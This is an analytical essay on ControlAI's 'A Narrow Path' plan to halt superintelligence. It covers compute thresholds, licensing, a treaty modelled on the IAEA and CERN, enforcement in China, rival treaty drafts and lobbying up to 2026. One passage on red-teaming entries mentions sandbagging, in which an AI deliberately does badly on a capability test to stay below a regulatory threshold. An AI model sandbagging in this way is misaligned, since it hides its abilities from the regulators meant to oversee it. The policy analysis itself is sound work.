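A reader of the announcement called better algorithms the plan's main weakness, because governments cannot easily block them by watching large data centres. The 20-year goal makes this a serious problem. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given level of ability only once every two years, they would need about a thousandth as much after 20 years. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would then take about 10²⁴, too little to require a training licence.

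A regulator can lower the thresholds, and ControlAI's brief proposes an AI Safety Board to set them. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. But lower thresholds cover smaller computers and many more people. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says consumer computers can hopefully stay exempt from monitoring, except where dangerous work needs very little compute or advanced models have already spread.

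Using more compute after training causes a similar problem. OpenAI's o1 gives better answers by spending longer on each question, and a limit on training compute does not count that extra work. When Docker asked whether this invalidated the whole approach, Miotti said it "challenges it, but it doesn't invalidate it", and pointed to the rules on self-improvement and breakout, which apply to an AI of any size. The proposal listed under Miotti's name in *How to Catch a GPU* also regulates compute used after training, but gives no figure.

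Miotti's other safeguard is to compare AIs with remote workers on the same tasks. An AI that outperformed the workers would be treated as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute it had used. This is a sensible test because it measures an AI's abilities, which the plan is meant to limit. But somebody would have to choose the tasks, and an AI might beat the workers at some of them and fail at others.

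### The regulator, and what stays legal

Under the plan, a national regulator independent of politicians would enforce these rules. According to *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, an analysis of Phase 0, the regulator could shut down a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke licences, fire teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases it could dissolve a company and auction its assets. The 2025 brief adds the power to delete AI systems but does not mention dissolving companies.

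One forum reader worried about who would press the kill switch in an emergency. Shutting down a model is expensive for its developer and for the company that supplies the compute, so both might hesitate. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if it shut down a model needlessly, then realised that the plan may already provide for this. The plan calls for controls built into the chips, and having the companies shut models down seems to be a temporary measure until those controls are widespread.

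Most uses of AI would remain legal. Scientists could use AlphaFold, hospitals could use AI to read scans, and developers could train smaller models without a training licence as long as they obeyed the prohibitions. Miotti expects that at current rates AI will automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence.

That promise is hard to reconcile with the test that compares an AI with remote workers. An AI that could do most people's jobs would probably outperform them, so it would need a licence. Many narrow systems, each doing one kind of work, might achieve the same automation without crossing that threshold, but the companies are not building AI that way. How much of the benefit remained would depend largely on how freely the regulator granted licences.

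### Checks by readers and a sprint to find faults

Another forum reader checked the sources in the plan's introduction and judged about half of its factual claims well supported. The plan cited an article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test in March 2023 to support its statement that recent history shows people can create AI to rival humanity. The reader thought the statement was probably true but that the article did not show it. Another claim relied on "reasonable" estimates and gave no source. The evidence that scientists, company leaders and politicians acknowledge the risk of extinction mostly held up, although the authors overstated what one report showed when they cited it as evidence that the US government recognises the risk.

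The reader also accepted a claim that companies say superintelligence is a matter of "when", not "if". A second reader disagreed, because the two sources used phrases such as "I expect" and "could arrive", and one was written in a personal capacity. If that objection is right, only one of the four claims holds up. The first reader considered this normal for advocacy, and none of it affects how the licences would work. But lawmakers will check the footnotes, because the plan calls for them to close companies over this danger.

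In June 2025 ControlAI invited more criticism of the plan through a sprint it hosted with Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research competitions on AI safety. Two of the plan's authors, Bilge and Kasten, gave feedback on the entry that became *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*. The paper mainly examines whether the rules would work in China, but it also describes a loophole that developers anywhere could use. They could train several models, each below the compute threshold, and then merge them into a much more capable one. The rule against unbounded AI would still apply to the merged model, but a regulator that relied on the company's paperwork might never learn that it existed.

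Another entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, reviewed all six policies. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on AI capabilities, an unfair licensing system and no preparation for rare disasters. Giftson proposed supervision from chip manufacture onwards, and a moratorium on all general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, but thought even that would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A reviewer praised the entry for raising sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately does badly on a test. This would undermine the comparison with remote workers, since an AI could stay below the threshold by hiding what it can do. The reviewer also agreed with Giftson that Phase 0 gives countries too little reason to join.

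## Phases 1 and 2, and the campaign to turn the plan into law

Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* proposes a treaty that would give countries a reason to join by sharing the benefits of powerful AI among its members and punishing countries that try to build it alone. Miotti and colleagues worry that national prohibitions will collapse under rivalry between states, since a government that obeys the rules while others race ahead will soon doubt that obeying them is worthwhile.

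### The treaty and its institutions

The treaty's inspectorate, the International AI Safety Commission, would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. The commission would track each member's computing power and check that its government licenses developers and enforces the Phase 0 conditions. Members could also monitor one another. A tribunal would judge disputes under the treaty.

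GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would be a joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Its researchers could do more advanced work than private companies would be allowed to do, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets. Once they had shown a result was safe, GUARD would share it with the countries that had signed.

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that inspectors could use old methods at first, because large data centres are easy to find and use a lot of electricity. Better methods would come later. Engineers are working on chips that could show whether a training run is authorised, whether the developer's licence is still valid and how much compute the run has used. Miotti thinks such chips would give inspectors a much clearer view of AI than they have of nuclear material.

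The same controls are supposed to stop terrorists and other rogue groups, who would need chips from a supply chain that a few companies dominate. The treaty would also stop developers from publishing the weights of the most powerful models, which anyone with enough hardware could use to run a copy. Docker, the podcast's host, asked about developers who hide a large training run by spreading it over a hundred data centres. Miotti answered that slow connections between the sites would make this inefficient, and that the treaty's members should sanction any country that tried it. The inefficiency would deter a criminal group more than a government, which could afford the extra computing.

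Docker also raised the common objection that nobody can enforce international law. Miotti replied that the IAEA works fairly well, that the Biological Weapons Convention has mostly held and that countries quickly banned human cloning. All three precedents are weaker than this suggests. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining the convention, which has no inspectors. The United States has no federal law against human cloning, and no binding worldwide treaty prohibits it. Scientists have held back anyway, perhaps because cloning a person brings little advantage, whereas superintelligence seems to promise its builder a great deal. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons after 80 years, far fewer than many people once feared.

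The plan copies another flaw of the nuclear model. When IAEA inspectors catch a country cheating, punishment is largely up to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. As one questioner at the London Futurists webinar objected, *A Narrow Path* gives major states a similar veto, so the commission might prove that one of them had broken the treaty and be unable to act.

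Speed is a further problem. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers think neither an AI treaty nor a new international institution is feasible soon, because ratification is slow and the United States, China and the European Union are rivals with different policies. One alternative is a framework convention, a broad treaty whose members fill in the details later. The standard example, the UN's climate convention, was slow to produce binding cuts in emissions. Countries adopted it in 1992, and the first protocol with such cuts took effect 13 years later, in 2005. *A Narrow Path* forecasts superintelligence within three to 15 years, so a framework convention on AI could take too long as well.

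Miotti replies to these doubts that the alternative is worse. If countries cannot agree to prevent superintelligence, one of them will have to force the others, and forcing a nuclear power risks nuclear war. This is a good reason to try for a treaty even if it will probably fail, but it does not make the treaty more likely to work.

### The trouble with GUARD

Miotti's 2023 proposals already included a joint laboratory that would be allowed to exceed the compute limit. A reader commenting on *International treaty for global compute caps* thought this exemption was a very bad idea. The case for a limit is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. If that is true, an international organisation could not build it any more safely than OpenAI or the American military.

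GUARD is open to the same objection. It would start work in Phase 1, but the science that is supposed to make powerful AI controllable is planned for Phase 2. In its defence, GUARD would not be allowed to build superintelligence, and its staff would have less reason to hurry without competitors. But a laboratory doing the world's most advanced AI research is also the most likely place for someone to build superintelligence by accident.

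Wood, who chaired the London Futurists webinar, suggested a different order a week later in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024). Wood would begin with a prohibition on everyone, like Phase 0. If the science of intelligence then went well, a single global body could take over the dangerous work. If it went badly, the world could halt all new AI. This order avoids the problem with GUARD but removes the laboratory meant to attract members in the early years.

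It is uncertain how much GUARD would attract other countries. Docker asked why a country such as Nigeria should give up faster growth for a promise of shared benefits, when much of what GUARD discovers could also be used as a weapon. Miotti conceded that GUARD might share some results only with member governments and withhold others entirely. An AI that designs medicines might also design pathogens, so Nigeria could receive the medicines but not the AI that designed them. A reader of the plan's announcement proposed that GUARD support itself by selling shares and subscriptions, as AI companies do. That would fund the laboratory but bring back the commercial pressure it is meant to remove.

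### The charge of authoritarianism

To stop superintelligence everywhere, some authority must be able to tell everyone on earth what they may not build. Docker pointed out that many people would find this unacceptable, and that some would rather accept the risks of the technology.

Miotti replied that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and people are glad of this and don't call it totalitarian. He accepted that safety means giving up some speed and freedom, but argued that delay would mean giving up more. If every household had technology as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, preventing disaster would require far more surveillance than people live under today. Rules that keep the technology in a few places need not interfere with everyone else.

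The comparison with nuclear controls works well as long as dangerous AI needs a huge data centre. Ordinary people have no use for enriched uranium, so nuclear controls barely affect them. But computers are everywhere, and regulators might eventually need to monitor those in offices and universities if better algorithms kept forcing them to lower their thresholds. Miotti's argument is therefore a strong case for acting early, but it doesn't show that the controls would stay as light as they began.

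A related worry is who would benefit. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), Wood warned that the few people who control AI close to the human level may be as dangerous as the AI. Miotti agrees that controllable AI would concentrate economic and military power, and says this is why GUARD must commit to sharing. The present race also concentrates power, in companies that have made no such commitment to other countries. But GUARD would have no competitors, so sharing would depend on whether its members could hold it to its promise.

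### How the treaty could fail in China

*Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, the analysis from ControlAI's 2025 sprint, examines what would happen if China signed and finds that the rules could break down at four levels.

The plan calls for regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", but this is hard to achieve in China's political system. Central government, local government and industry can all put pressure on a regulator, which might overlook small breaches at first and eventually a dangerous project. *Local Detours* recommends giving up on independence and copying China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators work inside ministries led by the Communist Party but are technically competent and accept IAEA inspections.

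Local officials are the next weak point, because they win promotion through growth and investment. During a 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and switching off monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials could protect a local AI company in the same way. A treaty can hardly include a statement of distrust in them, but it can offer them equipment and training, which would also let international staff see what was going on.

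Companies might evade the rules too. The retailer Pinduoduo put malware in its shopping apps to collect users' data and interfere with rivals, and nobody inside the company had the independence to stop it. *Local Detours* suggests building monitoring into chips, and perhaps giving a role to the Party committees that already exist inside many technology firms.

The fourth difficulty is that these remedies rely heavily on the central government. A Party strong enough to make officials and companies obey the treaty could also order them to ignore it. While China depends on foreign chips, it has a reason to comply, because it could lose access to them. Once it can make equally good chips at home, that threat will no longer work. *Local Detours* criticizes *A Narrow Path* for leaving the problem until Phase 1, and proposes incentives from the beginning. Defectors would face sanctions, while members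 would receive access to advanced chips, prominent positions at GUARD and a share of the profits from any safe AGI.

The same logic applies to the United States, which is ahead in AI and would give up its lead by signing. *Local Detours* says that America and its leading laboratories may currently be the larger obstacle, and that treating China as incapable of compliance could wreck negotiations before they start. That seems right, since China can defect only once there is a treaty, and there won't be one unless the United States wants it.

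### Phase 2: learning to measure intelligence

If the treaty holds, Phase 2 would use the time to develop "transformative AI", which could automate whatever work people chose to hand over but would remain a tool. Miotti imagines something like AlphaFold, extended to most of chemistry and biology.

The first task is to develop a science of intelligence, including a way to measure it. Miotti compares the present state of AI to the study of heat before thermometers. People first put one hand in cold water and the other in hot, and recorded how different they felt. From these crude observations they developed temperature scales, which made precise predictions possible. Anyone can see that a mouse is more intelligent than a flower, and a flower more than a rock, but nobody can say how many mice would equal GPT-4 in intelligence. With a proper scale, governments could limit intelligence directly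 instead of using compute as a proxy.

Miotti would begin with Phase 0's comparison between AIs and remote workers. He thinks ordinary benchmarks are little help because they mostly rank AIs against each other, and developers soon train their models to beat those benchmarks.

Temperature was a fortunate case, however, because two objects left in contact reach the same temperature, so there was a single quantity to measure. Intelligence may have no such quantity. An AI can be better than a person at mathematics and worse at running a shop, so which one ranks higher depends on the task tested. If Leahy is right that intelligence is only a collection of smaller tasks, Phase 2 could produce many useful measurements but no single threshold for a regulator to set.

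The other main task is to build AI that is safe by design. Developers would write an exact specification of what a system may and may not do, and prove mathematically that it complies. Engineers already do this for some military helicopter and nuclear software. Proving compliance for a whole AI system would be far harder, so Miotti suggests starting with its core components, or with limited claims such as what a system can do without internet access. AI has since become much better at writing proofs that computers can check, which should help. But a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and nobody knows how to specify "does not harm people" for every situation.

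Docker doubted that theory has to come first, since engineers built steam engines long before anyone understood them. Miotti answered that people can learn from one exploding factory, but not from an accident that kills everyone. The makers of the first atomic bomb could at least calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere, because they had a theory. He added that some later bombs were far more powerful than their designers expected. This supports his call for caution but raises a problem for Phase 2, because those designers erred despite having an excellent theory.

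### Two later plans

Two plans published since *A Narrow Path* share its aim but set different limits. The first is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training above 10²² FLOP.

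*A Narrow Path* bans training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the institute's draft. It would let a company train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, at about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without a licence, but the institute's draft would ban training it. Monitoring would begin with models of about a billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens, small enough to run on a phone. People could keep using today's safe applications.

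Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. This would address the largest gap in Miotti's compute limits, which is that they don't cover better algorithms. But it makes the charge of authoritarianism harder to answer, because governments would have to police ideas as well as machines. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

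The second plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared in July 2026 and would delay superintelligence until 2040, about 14 years later. A 20-year delay counted from the publication of *A Narrow Path* would end in 2044. Governments may find a date easier to accept than an open-ended halt, but no one can promise that the science will be ready by that date.

All these plans need to show that a treaty is the best way to avert the danger from AI and that countries must enact one now, but they tend to argue for these claims too briefly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the reasoning of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a similar treaty, and finds that the book argues much more fully for the danger than for either claim. *A Narrow Path* does better on the first claim, since it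 at least describes the institutions and how they would work.

### From plan to parliament

ControlAI began asking legislators to adopt its plan. Its Direct Institutional Plan of 2025 asks citizens and the group's own staff to contact lawmakers, explain the danger and press for a ban. *The Compendium* had asked readers to take part in politics but said little about how, and the 2025 plan gave them a specific task.

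ControlAI tried out the campaign mainly in Britain. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (May 2025), by ControlAI's Leticia García, describes meetings with British parliamentarians that began in late 2024. In December 2025 the Guardian reported, in "Scores of UK parliamentarians join call to regulate most powerful AI systems", that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined a campaign coordinated by ControlAI. They included MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

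This is a remarkable result for a small group, and ControlAI can fairly take credit for it. But the supporters had called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much less than a 20-year prohibition, so a politician could sign and still oppose most of Phase 0.

The campaign became more ambitious in 2026. ControlAI took it to Canada in June. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward a bill, and in September more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two Houses, signed a letter to press the case. The government refused, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without ministers' support. The letter does not show whether support had fallen since December, because the earlier count included members of the devolved legislatures.

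In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The bill has much in common with Phase 0, but this is not evidence that ControlAI influenced it, since many other people were calling for a ban by 2026.

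In November Casar named a ban on AI that builds better AI, a narrower measure, as a priority for the next Congress. The ban is close to the first condition of Phase 0, which one early reader of *A Narrow Path* had wanted to drop because they thought it was too unpopular to pass. Sanders has continued to ask for the whole package, and he again called for both a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December ("Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban", Newsweek, December 2026).
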